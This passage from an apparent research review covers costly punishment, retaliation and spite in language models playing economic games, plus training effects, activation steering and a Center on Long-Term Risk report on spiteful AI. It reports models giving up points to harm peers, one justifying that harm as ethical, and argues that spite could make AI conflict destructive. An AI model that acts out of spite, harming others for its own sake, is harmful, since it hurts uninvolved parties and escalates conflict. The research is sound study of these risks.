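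Teo also found almost no link between being punished in one round and punishing others in the next (correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.12). But the punishment prompt listed only the current round's contributions, with no record of earlier punishment. The models therefore had no information to base retaliation on, so the experiment can't show that they lack a tendency to retaliate. Any punishments that the program failed to read would also make a real link look weaker.

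Small models may also have targeted generous players by accident. The prompt listed each member's contribution and then asked for a number from 0 to 10 for each member. A model that partly copied the listed contributions would punish the largest contributor most. Listing the amount each member kept, instead of the amount each gave, would test this, because a model that copies numbers would then punish the free riders most.

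### Four names for the same sanction

Teo also tested four of the model sizes with different names for the sanction (deduction, fee, points or punishment), keeping its price and effect the same. The table shows final contributions out of 20 tokens.

| Model size (billion parameters) | No sanction | Deduction | Fee | Points | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
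| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

Calling the sanction "punishment", the harshest of the four names, led to the highest contributions in three of the four model sizes and the lowest in the 7-billion-parameter model. Teo concludes that the sanction lowers contributions because of its economic cost, not its name. Contributions were lower with the sanction than without it in 15 of the 16 combinations of name and model size, which supports this conclusion.

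But the sanction's name still made a large difference. In the 14-billion-parameter model, contributions were almost 5 tokens higher when the sanction was called "punishment" than when it was called "points". That gap is larger than the one between having a sanction and having none in the main comparison. The names' ranking varied across model sizes, so these gaps may be noise or may reflect how each model interprets each word.

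### Messages and punishment

People in groups can also talk, which costs less than punishing. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou tested communication in a public goods game with a punishment stage. Each group contained Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024. In some games, each player sent the others one word before contributing.

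| Pot multiplied by | Messages | Share of tokens contributed (%) | Average total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48 | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71 | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | No | 55 | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100 | 480.0 |

With the usual multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions but lowered payoffs. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that players who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. If all these games lasted ten rounds, the missing earnings imply that each player spent about 1.8 tokens per round on punishment without messages and about 3.9 with them.

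Judging by the payoffs, however, the games may have had different lengths. When the pot is multiplied by 4 and everyone contributes everything, each player earns 80 tokens per round, or 800 over ten rounds. The reported 480 is exactly six rounds' worth. The games without messages must have lasted longer than six rounds, because in the 1.6 version, players contributing 48 percent would earn at most 155 tokens over six rounds, even with no punishment. If games with messages lasted six rounds and the others ten, messages raised earnings in the 1.6 version from about 18 to about 21 tokens per round. The increase in contributions is therefore more reliable than the fall in earnings.

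The perfect cooperation in the other version should also be interpreted with care. With four players and a multiplier of 4, a contributor gets back every token it puts in, so it loses nothing by helping the others. Messages may have reassured the players, but the players had no incentive to free ride in the first place. A group drawn from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview went from a cooperation rate of zero to 100 percent in this version.

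Players could punish in all of these games, so the experiment can't show whether punishment helped. It does show that the option to punish was not enough on its own to get players to contribute fully, even when contributing was free. To compare the effects of messages and punishment, researchers would need to run the same game with messages only, punishment only, both and neither.

One player's explanation suggests how misdirected punishment can do harm. In the last round of a game without messages, a copy of Qwen2.5-72B noted that others had punished it heavily although it had contributed about as much as the group average. It contributed nothing that round, partly because there would be no later rounds in which to cooperate or punish.

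### Rules that groups write for themselves

In most of these experiments, each player decides when to punish, whereas human communities often agree on rules first. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) compared rules that models wrote for themselves with rules that a search program found for them. The study used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025.

Groups of six copies of a language model played a 40-round public goods game in which a player could spend 1 token to remove 3 from another player. Every ten rounds, a program eliminated the poorest player. Some groups had no rules, while others proposed and voted on rules every ten rounds. A third set of groups received rules from a search in which a language model repeatedly revised a list of rules and kept the versions that scored best in test games.

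The search produced three rules. Players should contribute all 10 of their tokens, announce that they will do so, and spend a total of 1 token per round on punishing anyone who contributed less. Groups with these rules had an average productivity score of 0.74, compared with 0.56 for groups that wrote their own rules and 0.48 for groups with none. The score measures players' average wealth relative to what full cooperation would bring.

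The punishment rule may have contributed little to this result. Niranjani and colleagues report no spending on punishment in any public goods game, although their overall scores imply that groups without rules spent about 2 percent of their tokens on it and groups with the rules from the search spent none. Any benefit from punishment under those rules must therefore have come from the threat, as with Claude in the donor game. But the first rule told every player to contribute everything, and obedient models would have done so without a threat. Testing the other two rules without the punishment rule would show whether it mattered.

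None of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules, across three games, adopted a rule that members should pay to punish one another. But 29 of them did adopt penalties, such as a 5 percent deduction for contributing too little, though nothing in the games carried these out. Niranjani and colleagues infer that a self-governing group is reluctant to sanction its own members. The adoption of penalties suggests instead that these groups were willing to sanction members but expected someone else to do it.

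The prompts also differed, in that the one for the search listed paying to punish among the players' actions, while the printed template that asked players to propose rules did not. Ten of the 30 groups played the public goods game, the only one of the three games with an explicit option to pay to punish.

The rules from the search also failed when the researchers multiplied the pot by 0.75 instead of 1.5. Every contribution then destroyed value, but players kept contributing as instructed. Enforcing contributions helps a group only when contributing is worthwhile, so these groups scored worse than groups with no rules. Groups that wrote their own rules scored best, because their members could see the new multiplier.

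*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested self-government in *GovSim*, a simulated fishery where the stock collapses if agents don't limit their catch. Five agents wrote and voted on their own rules, which the program enforced. Self-government raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when there were too few fish to feed everyone. The experiment tested self-government as a whole, so it can't show how much any sanctions contributed.

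### Who pays for enforcement

In Ng and Shen's marketplace, traders earned least when they had to pay to punish one another, which suggests that it matters who bears the cost of a penalty. In another version, a program monitored the market, fined traders who cheated repeatedly and eventually suspended them for three rounds. The table shows honest traders' average earnings in four of the eight versions. The researchers added programmed cheats after rounds 50, 100 and 150.

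| Version | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders pay to punish | 189 | 160 | 685 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Automatic fines | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Optional mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |

The mediator was a program that carried out a trade for both sides, so neither could take the goods without paying. Ng and Shen conclude that preventing cheating works better than punishing it. But the automatic fines were also a punishment, and honest traders' earnings held up under them as the cheats arrived. Honest traders spent nothing on these fines and did not have to decide whom to punish.

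Each version was run only once, so the 79-point difference between automatic fines and messages alone could easily be due to chance. The 524-point difference between messages alone and paid punishment is less likely to be.

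## What training contributes

Different models often punish at different rates under the same prompt, so part of the difference must come from how developers built them. Developers choose the text a base model learns from, train the model to follow instructions, and usually adjust it further using ratings of its answers. They repeat this process for each generation. The most direct test would give a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same low offers and the same chance to pay to fine the other player. No published study appears to have done this. The closest studies use games without paid punishment, so their evidence on punishment is indirect.

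### Developers and generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, with 25 models from seven developers playing 38 games in 51,906 trials. The models played similarly in games that reward calculation. In coordination games, the standard deviation across models was 6 percent of the mean. But cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, averaged over ten games that include prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games.

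Affonso also ran an ultimatum game and a third-party punishment game, but reports no rejection or punishment rates for either. The ultimatum results cover only offers. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent of the money, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. The study's evidence on retaliation therefore comes from repeated games. The table shows how often selected models cooperated overall, after the other player cooperated, and after the other player defected. The last column is the difference between the two conditional rates, in percentage points.

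| Model | Overall (%) | After cooperation (%) | After defection (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 38.5 | 62.9 | 5.6 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.3 | 10.5 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
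| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 | 54.0 | 11.1 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.0 | 54.8 | 8.8 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 | −7.9 |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5 | 48.3 | 24.1 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 49.4 | 70.7 | 7.4 | 63.3 |

The difference between how often a model defected after a partner's defection and after a partner's cooperation shows how strongly it retaliated. GPT-5 mini defected after 97 percent of its partners' defections and about 90 percent of their cooperative moves, so its partners' moves hardly affected its choices. Claude Opus 4.6 defected after 96 percent of defections but only 7 percent of cooperative moves.

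Retaliation changed as much between generations as between developers. It rose from 6 to 83 points over three generations of Google's Flash models, while in OpenAI's mini models it went from 49 to 57 and then fell to 8. Affonso concludes that the developer is the main predictor of cooperation, but this fits only Anthropic well. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69 and 72 percent of the time. OpenAI's eight models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 percent, a range about twice the gap between the two developers' averages.

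The trends across generations are also less regular than they first appear. The 33-fold fall in cooperation that Affonso reports for OpenAI is from GPT-4o mini to the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Cooperation fell eightfold from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated about as often as GPT-4o mini. At Google, cooperation fell from 56 percent in Gemini 3 Pro to 36 percent in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

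Some of these gaps reflect differences in the opponents the models faced. Nine larger models played only against programmed strategies, while the other 16 also played against one another. Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72 percent of the preceding rounds and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 50 percent. If Haiku had faced the same mix of cooperation and defection as Opus and responded at its usual rates, the gap between them would have shrunk from about 32 points to 17. But Opus may have prompted some of its partners' cooperation, because strategies such as tit-for-tat cooperate more with a cooperative player.

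The Gemini 3 models almost never cooperated right after a partner defected, which fits both tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Affonso calls them "grudge-holders" and likens them to grim trigger, but the rate of cooperation right after a defection doesn't show how long the models kept defecting once a partner had returned to cooperation.

Nobody can retaliate after the last of the ten rounds, so behavior in that round is a clearer sign of what sustains cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 percent of the time in round 9 and never in round 10, which is consistent with only the threat of retaliation having kept it cooperating. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 57 percent in round 10, compared with the 10 to 20 percent that Affonso cites for people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 61 to 32 percent.

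Affonso suggests that Anthropic's practice of training models on written principles may explain its models' consistency, but acknowledges that the cause cannot be identified from the data. The companies' models also differ in size, training text and much else. Reasoning probably doesn't explain the gaps in this study, because turning it on changed cooperation by 2 points or less in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

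### One model before and after training

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoided many of these problems by comparing three versions of the same model: the base model, a version that had also been trained to imitate sample answers (supervised fine-tuning), and a version trained further with rewards for preferred or correct answers. The study covered seven open model families with up to 8 billion parameters. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds, and the prompt gave a 99 percent chance of another round.

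The table shows average cooperation when players could see up to 40 past rounds. In each cell, the first figure is for the payoffs most favourable to cooperation and the second for the least favourable.

| Game | Base (%) | After imitation (%) | After reward training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60 → 57 | 43 → 34 | 42 → 31 |
| Paying to benefit two others | 54 → 54 | 16 → 13 | 12 → 9 |
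| Limiting use of a shared resource | 68 → 66 | 31 → 27 | 24 → 20 |
| Volunteering when one volunteer is enough | 81 → 70 | 52 → 42 | 46 → 34 |
| Joining a project that needs enough members | 87 → 87 | 81 → 75 | 85 → 76 |

Training made the models in these families less cooperative. Most of the change came with the imitation step, before the training on human ratings that researchers often blame for odd behaviour in games.

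However, the base models may not have been more generous. In the second game they cooperated 54 percent of the time regardless of the payoffs, which is close to the rate expected from random choice. Training may have taught the models to use the payoffs rather than made them selfish. But random choice cannot explain the base models' rates of 70 to 87 percent in the last two games.

When the visible history grew from two rounds to 40, cooperation fell by about 1 point in base models, 8 after imitation training and 11 after reward training. Retaliation could explain the larger drops in trained models, because a longer record contains more defections to answer, but these models also defected more and so had worse histories to respond to. When Liu and colleagues gave the base and trained models identical records in a separate test, the models' choices depended on whether the prompt described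 a final round or possible future rounds. This suggests that the models were calculating future gains as well as reacting to past treatment. None of the seven games let a player pay to punish.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well models predict people's choices rather than how the models themselves play. They compared the probabilities that 120 base models and their trained counterparts assigned to 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons.

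The bargaining game is the closest to an ultimatum game, since players accept or reject offers and get nothing if they never agree. In its first round, the trained models predicted better than the base models in 61 of 93 comparisons. From the second round on, the base models did better in 82 of 86. The trained models also did better in most comparisons in one-shot matrix games. Shapira and colleagues argue that training favours behaviour that people approve of, such as fairness and cooperation, over things they actually do, such as bluffing and retaliating.

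Their explanation has a simple mathematical form. In the standard theory of reward training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × exp(approval ÷ t)

where a smaller t means a stronger push towards approved answers. Suppose a base model rejects a low offer 30 percent of the time, raters score acceptance 1 point higher, and t is 0.5. Training divides the odds of rejection by exp(2), or about 7.4, and the rejection rate falls to about 5 percent. If raters preferred the responder to stand up to unfairness, the same formula would raise the rate to 76 percent. The theory therefore predicts that training will exaggerate a preference, but it doesn't predict whether models will punish more or less.

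Liu and colleagues' models became less cooperative after the kind of training that is supposed to favour cooperation. This result is easier to reconcile with the other study if the approved answer to a game is often the textbook one. In the one-shot games, the trained models' predictions correlated more strongly with the game-theoretic solution than the base models' did (0.41 versus 0.28 on average). A textbook responder accepts any positive offer, so training towards textbook answers could help explain why many chatbots do too. Testing this would require the base versions of those chatbots.

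Yadav and colleagues attribute distorted role-play in bargaining to training on human ratings, partly because rewording the prompts made little difference. They tested rewording only on GPT-4o. The result makes wording a less likely cause, but it doesn't show that any particular stage of training is responsible.

### Inequity aversion estimated from gifts

In Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion, a dislike of being behind (a) leads a player to reject low offers, and a dislike of being ahead (b) leads a player to give money away. A dictator who gives a share p of up to half keeps 1 − p and is ahead by 1 − 2p, so the outcome is worth

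(1 − p) − b(1 − 2p)

Each point the dictator gives away lowers their own payoff by 1 and narrows the gap by 2. A dictator with b above 0.5 should therefore give exactly half, and one with b below 0.5 should give nothing.

Real answers vary more than this. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) therefore added random noise to the value of each possible gift and estimated the a, the b and the amount of noise that made each model's actual gifts most likely. Their estimates imply that OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives half about 5.5 times as often as 40 percent and 2.4 times as often as 60 percent. The first ratio depends on b and the second on a.

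The table converts their estimates from logarithms and adds Corazzini and colleagues' results for Gemma-7B and the pooled human means. The last column shows the offer below which each player should reject, a ÷ (1 + 2a).

| Player | Dislike of being ahead (b) | Dislike of being behind (a) | Implied threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 43 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 39 |
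| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 40 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 39 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.82 | 1.66 | 38 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 39 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 39 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 41 |
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 34 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.54 | 0.45 | 24 |
| People | 0.33 | 0.47 | 24 |

Cook and colleagues conclude that all the models they could estimate, except Llama 4 Maverick, dislike inequality much more than people do. The high values of b reflect gifts close to half. The high values of a are much weaker evidence, because a dictator falls behind only by giving away more than half. A model that rarely gives that much gets a high a, even though it has never faced an unfair offer. The thresholds in the last column are therefore not good predictions of how often these models would reject offers.

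Corazzini and colleagues conclude that Gemma-7B dislikes being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of the usual human pattern. But they estimated b, its aversion to being ahead, from its average offer in an ultimatum game, where a proposer may offer more just to avoid rejection, so some of the apparent aversion could be caution.

Microsoft made two reasoning versions of Phi 4 by training the original model further, which allows a comparison within one family. Averaged over three ways of describing the dictator's role, the original gave about 50 percent and the reasoning versions gave just under 40 percent. Yet the estimates of b are higher for the reasoning versions, which would imply larger gifts. The gifts are safer evidence than the estimates, and they suggest that the extra training made the model less generous.

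The estimates also depend on the model treating the problem as one of sharing. When Cook and colleagues described the same choice as a currency trade, the Llama 4 models gave nothing. Gemma 3 gave nothing even in the ordinary dictator game, so the researchers could not estimate its parameters.

### Steering a model's internal activity

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by steering it, without retraining it or rewriting the prompt. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses. Steering adds a chosen list of numbers, called a direction, to these activations.

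Cook and colleagues found their direction by giving a model pairs of almost identical prompts. One told it to be a "rationally optimizing agent" and the other a "fair and equitable agent". They subtracted the activations for the fair prompt from those for the rational prompt, which cancels most of what the prompts share. For example, if a layer had only two activations, (1, 2) for the rational prompt and (3, 1) for the fair one, the direction would be (−2, 1). Adding half of it to new activations of (2, 2) gives (1, 2.5), which moves them towards the rational side, and subtracting half moves them towards the fair side.

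The pairs all described the currency trade, but the direction also worked in the dictator game. Adding more of it moved gifts towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3, which never shared by default, began to share at extreme strengths, so training had not removed its ability to do so. Cook and colleagues did not steer a responder, so their experiment does not test punishment.

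Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, did steer a responder. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in an ultimatum game with 100 tokens and found directions in two ways:

- **A probe.** They recorded the model's activations at layer 48 of 80 as it considered offers, and labelled each case by whether it accepted. A simple statistical model then learned which combination of activations best separated acceptances from rejections. They added that combination back at a chosen strength.
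- **A sparse autoencoder.** This is a second, smaller network that translates activations into a list of features, each with a readable description. They raised a feature linked to altruism, translated the list back into activations and let the model continue.

Without steering, the model accepted offers above about 30 tokens. A prompt telling it to be altruistic lowered this threshold to about 10. With the probe, Fan and colleagues could set the threshold anywhere from about 30 to 60. Prompts containing worked examples moved it across a similarly wide range, from about 10 to 40.

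Araujo and Uhlig asked another copy of Llama 3.3 70B to state the lowest share it would accept, and its answers averaged only 10 percent. The model may therefore reject actual offers above the minimum it states, although the two prompts differed in other ways.

Fan and colleagues labelled acceptance as altruism, which makes the probe hard to interpret because a selfish responder also accepts low offers. The model also accepted high offers more often, so the probe may have learned to detect large offers. Adding the probe's direction could then make a small offer look larger to the model without changing its attitude to fairness. A threshold of 60 supports this doubt, since a responder with that threshold rejects an equal split, which inequity aversion cannot explain. A better probe would compare acceptances and rejections of the same offer.

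In *Sparks of Rationality*, inducing sadness or disgust made most models reject more often. This comes closer to changing a motive, because the study's directions represented those emotions rather than acceptance.

### Training on moral choices

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a narrower task, is the most direct way to test whether training can create or remove a tendency to punish. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o towards either self-interested or moral preferences. This changed how often the model cooperated as the second player in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, where the second player sees the first player's move before choosing.

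The study also shows that a prompt could easily hide such an effect. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o cooperated 95 percent of the time as second player, whether the first player had cooperated or defected. After the researchers refined the prompt, the same model cooperated 98 percent of the time with cooperators and 2 percent with defectors. This retaliation was not costly punishment, because defecting against a defector always earned more than cooperating (15 points instead of 10 in one version of the game).

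Tennant and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its choices. According to Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, they used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and produced cooperative models with a reward of the form

game payoff + w × moral judgement of the action

where w sets how much the moral judgement counts. What this does to retaliation depends on which actions the judgement condemns. Suppose mutual defection earns 1 point, cooperating with a defector earns 0 and the moral penalty is 3. If the penalty applies to every defection, retaliating earns −2, and the model learns to cooperate even with defectors. If it applies only to defecting against a partner who has just cooperated, retaliating still earns 1 and the model keeps doing it.

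The training partner also matters. In Singh's own version, models trained against tit-for-tat, which defects only after the model has defected, so they couldn't learn from it how to respond to an unprovoked betrayal. Singh then tested the models on moral dilemmas, not on punishment.

Harmful fine-tuning could have the opposite effect. Affonso cites research by Betley and colleagues showing that training models on a narrow task made them misbehave in unrelated areas. No one has tested whether such models would also become spiteful or punish generous players. Researchers could start with the seven families in Liu and colleagues' study, because their developers have released both the base and trained versions. They could fine-tune both versions on the same harmful material, then give them ultimatum offers and a chance to pay to fine other players.

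## What a punishing choice reveals about motives and about conduct elsewhere

A model that rejects 2 dollars out of 10 may be avoiding an unequal result, paying back a stingy proposer or trying to get better offers later. It may also be acting out of spite, or repeating what it has read about people in this game. The refusal looks the same in every case, but the motives should lead to different behaviour in other situations. A model that punishes only to deter should stop when nobody can learn from it, whereas a spiteful model would also harm players who had done nothing wrong.

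Saying that a model has a motive can simply mean that its refusals disappear when one feature of the game changes and persist when another does. It need not imply that the model feels anything.

### Four changes to one refusal

Researchers can change the game by letting the proposer keep its 8 dollars even if the responder refuses, by having a lottery rather than the proposer set the offer, or by making sure that the players meet only once and never learn each other's identity. They can also drop the offer, so that both players start with 10 dollars and one may pay 1 dollar to remove 4 from the other, who has done nothing.

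| Motive for rejecting 2 out of 10 | Proposer keeps its share | Lottery sets the offer | One anonymous meeting | Nobody did wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | Accept | Reject | Reject | No harm |
| Retaliation | Accept | Accept | Reject | No harm |
| Deterrence | Accept | Accept | Accept | No harm |
| Spite | Accept | Reject | Reject | Harm |
| Anger, whatever the effect | Reject | Probably accept | Reject | No harm |
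| Recall of the famous game | Reject, if the model misses the change | Reject, if the model misses the change | Reject | Depends on what the model has read |

If the proposer keeps its 8 dollars even when the responder refuses, refusing costs the responder 2 dollars and leaves it 8 dollars behind instead of 6. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, refusing is then worse than accepting by 2 + 2a, where a is the weight the responder puts on being behind, so no amount of inequity aversion can explain a refusal. Retaliation and spite can't explain it either, because refusing doesn't harm the proposer.

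A simple formula for spite is own payoff − k × the other's payoff, where k measures how much a player values the other's losses. Rejecting an offer of 2 out of 10 gives up 2 to remove 8, so a spiteful player rejects when k is above 0.25. Paying 1 to remove 4 has the same price per dollar removed, so a player who rejects out of spite should also pay when both players start with 10. An inequity-averse player should not, because it would lose a dollar and turn an equal outcome into 9 against 6.

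In this scheme, only the game in which nobody did wrong distinguishes inequity aversion from spite. Researchers therefore need the same model to play several versions of the game.

### How people respond to the changes

Economists call the version in which the proposer keeps its share after a rejection the impunity game. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) compared it with the ordinary game in ten laboratory sessions. Proposers could offer either half of the total or 20 percent. Only the responders knew which game they were playing, so proposers made unfair offers about equally often in both.

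Responders rejected 33.3 percent of the unfair offers in the ordinary game but 6.5 percent in the impunity game, even though they reported more anger in the impunity game. Most rejections in the ordinary game therefore depended on their effect on the proposer. Deterrence can't explain these rejections well, because proposers learned only their total earnings, after all 48 games.

Earlier studies disagree about the impunity game, and some found about as many refusals as in the ordinary game. One proposed explanation is that people refuse more when the instructions use the words "accept" and "reject". But Buskens and colleagues used those words and still found few refusals.

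Inequity aversion and retaliation both predict a drop in their experiment, so even the large one they found can't distinguish the two motives. To do that, researchers need to vary whether the other player meant to be unfair. *Testing Theories of Fairness* did this with people and found that theories based only on payoffs or only on intentions failed, while theories that combined the two fitted the data. Klempt (2012), in *Fairness, spite, and intentions*, tried to separate similar motives for punishment in a prisoner's dilemma. If people act from a mixture of motives, a model trained on their writing could too.

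### Models that refuse when refusing hurts nobody

In an early study of models, *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) turned economic games into everyday stories, written by paid workers and by OpenAI's text-davinci-002. They called one game an ultimatum game but used the impunity version, in which the proposer keeps its share after a refusal, because they could not find convincing reasons for the proposer to lose its share too.

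Among the instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3, all now long out of date, larger ones more often favoured rejecting stingy offers. Size made little difference in versions without that tuning. Retaliation, spite and inequity aversion would each lead a player to accept in this game, so none of them can explain why a model that understood the rules would refuse. Chan and colleagues describe the game as a measure of "injured reputation". The models may also have recalled the ordinary game, or just written what an insulted person would do.

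Deterrence is harder to rule out as a motive. Telling the models that the players would meet once or repeatedly made no significant difference to their choices. A model that punished to deter should have responded to this information, but the models may simply have ignored it. In separate conversations about the stories, text-davinci-003 often mentioned relationships and reputation, although nothing in those prompts said that the players would meet again. If the models assumed a continuing relationship, they might have refused offers to influence what the proposer would offer later.

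When the researchers rechecked a sample of the machine-written sharing stories that paid checkers had approved, they disagreed with 28 percent of the approvals. The study also had no version in which a refusal took away the proposer's share, so we can't tell how many refusals would have depended on causing that harm. Testing a current model on both versions would be inexpensive, and the difference between the two refusal rates would be more informative than either rate alone.

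### Harm to a player who did nothing wrong

Economists designed the joy-of-destruction game to find harm that fairness cannot explain. In Abbink and Sadrieh's *The pleasure of being nasty* (2009), two players each received money and decided at the same time how much of the other player's money to destroy. In a version without fear of retaliation, people destroyed money in almost 40 percent of decisions. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) charged players for the damage. People destroyed more when there was a chance that the other player would lose the money anyway, although this gave them no strategic reason to destroy it.

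*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants who could harm others without earning anything from it. People did so in about 30 percent of cases. The rate ranged from 14 percent in cooperation games where players could punish back to 60 percent in games built around feuds. In the games most similar to the joy-of-destruction game, people destroyed less often when doing so cost them money.

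Karakostas and colleagues left out the ultimatum game and games with a single round of punishment, partly because punishment in those games can be meant to help. Someone who fines an average contributor may be antisocial or may hope for a larger contribution next time. Most studies of language models use these games.

No published joy-of-destruction experiment appears to have used language models as the players. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) tested people, who could spend their own tokens to destroy the bonuses of others who had relied on a model. The design made the bonuses look undeserved, so participants could have destroyed them out of disapproval as well as spite.

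The nearest test of models is a points game in Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues' *neuralFOMO* (2025). Each of eight models chose among four options that gave points to itself and to a peer. One set of options was:

| Option | Model's own points | Peer's points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −2 |
| D | −1 | −6 |

Choosing D instead of A lowers the model's score by 6 points and the peer's by 13. The paper describes this as a set in which earning more also widens the lead, but here the model widens its lead by earning less. Inequity aversion can explain B, which avoids being behind. It can't explain C or D, because both give the model fewer points than B and increase its lead. Llama 4 Maverick moved from moderate options to ones that greatly reduced the peer's score, even though they also reduced its own.

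Some of the apparently ethical choices were also harmful. In another set, option A gave the model 5 points and the peer 7, while option B gave the model 4 and the peer 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B every time and justified it on ethical grounds. Claude wrote that B let both models gain, but A would have given both of them more. By choosing B, each model gave up 1 point to leave the peer 5 points worse off. Under a stricter test, this would count as costly harm to a player who had done nothing wrong.

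None of this establishes spite. The prompt described a competitive evaluation and included whether the model was ahead or behind, so a model may have given up points to take the lead. Ramamoorthy and colleagues also describe as spiteful a case in which Qwen3-30B gave up 4 points to lower its opponent's score, but it did so after seeing the opponent make an aggressive move, so retaliation explains the choice at least as well.

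In the first round of *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, some small models punished generous players who had also done nothing wrong, but these models may have been copying numbers from the prompt. A clearer test would drop the competition and any mention of rank, give both players equal amounts, and vary how many points the model must give up to destroy the other player's. It should also include an option that loses the model points without harming anyone. A model that chose this option as often as the harmful one would be careless with points rather than spiteful.

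### Why test for spite but keep deterrence

The practical case for such tests comes from *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a report by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between advanced AI systems. The report defines spite as a motivation to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. This is broader than the earlier meaning because it includes vengefulness, the wish to harm wrongdoers even when the harm achieves nothing.

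The group's main worry is that spite makes destructive conflict more attractive. Suppose two AI systems can settle a dispute for 5 points each, or one of them can start a fight that leaves it with 4 and its opponent with 1. A self-interested system settles, but a system fights if it values each point its opponent loses at more than a quarter of a point of its own (k above 0.25), because it gives up 1 point to make its opponent lose 4. A spiteful system might also cause harm when there is no dispute.

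The Center on Long-Term Risk focuses on preferences because it expects AI systems to preserve them more than other features of their behaviour. Reducing spite might then limit the damage even if developers failed to give a system the goals they intended. The group is not confident that this is possible.

Training could produce spite in several ways. If developers keep whichever system scores highest relative to its rivals, harming a rival helps a system as much as improving does. A system that imitates people may learn their tendency to take revenge even when they gain nothing from it. Training may also leave excessive threats uncorrected. If every system cooperates because the others would retaliate forever, none of them carries out the threat, so training never penalises its harshness. The group suggests, among other remedies, scoring systems on their own results instead of their rank and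 filtering the human examples they learn from.

The group still wants AI systems to punish in order to prevent bad behaviour, but without wanting the harm itself. Others could exploit a system that never punished, and it would be a poor ally against aggressors. Making a system less spiteful could also lead its rivals to offer it worse deals, although the group expects this effect to be small because rivals often won't know how spiteful it is. A spiteful system and one that punishes only to deter can fine the same free rider, so developers could not tell from a punishment rate alone whether they had removed spite or the ability to deter.

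One reader objected in a reply to the report that this distinction is unstable. The report lists spite as a possible commitment device, because others treat a system better if they believe it will accept losses to hurt them. The reader argued that if spite brings better treatment, it is a strategy rather than an end in itself.

The answer is to separate what a system wants from why training produced it. In an ultimatum game over a total of 1, a responder with spite k rejects any share s for which s − k(1 − s) is below zero, or

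s < k ÷ (1 + k)

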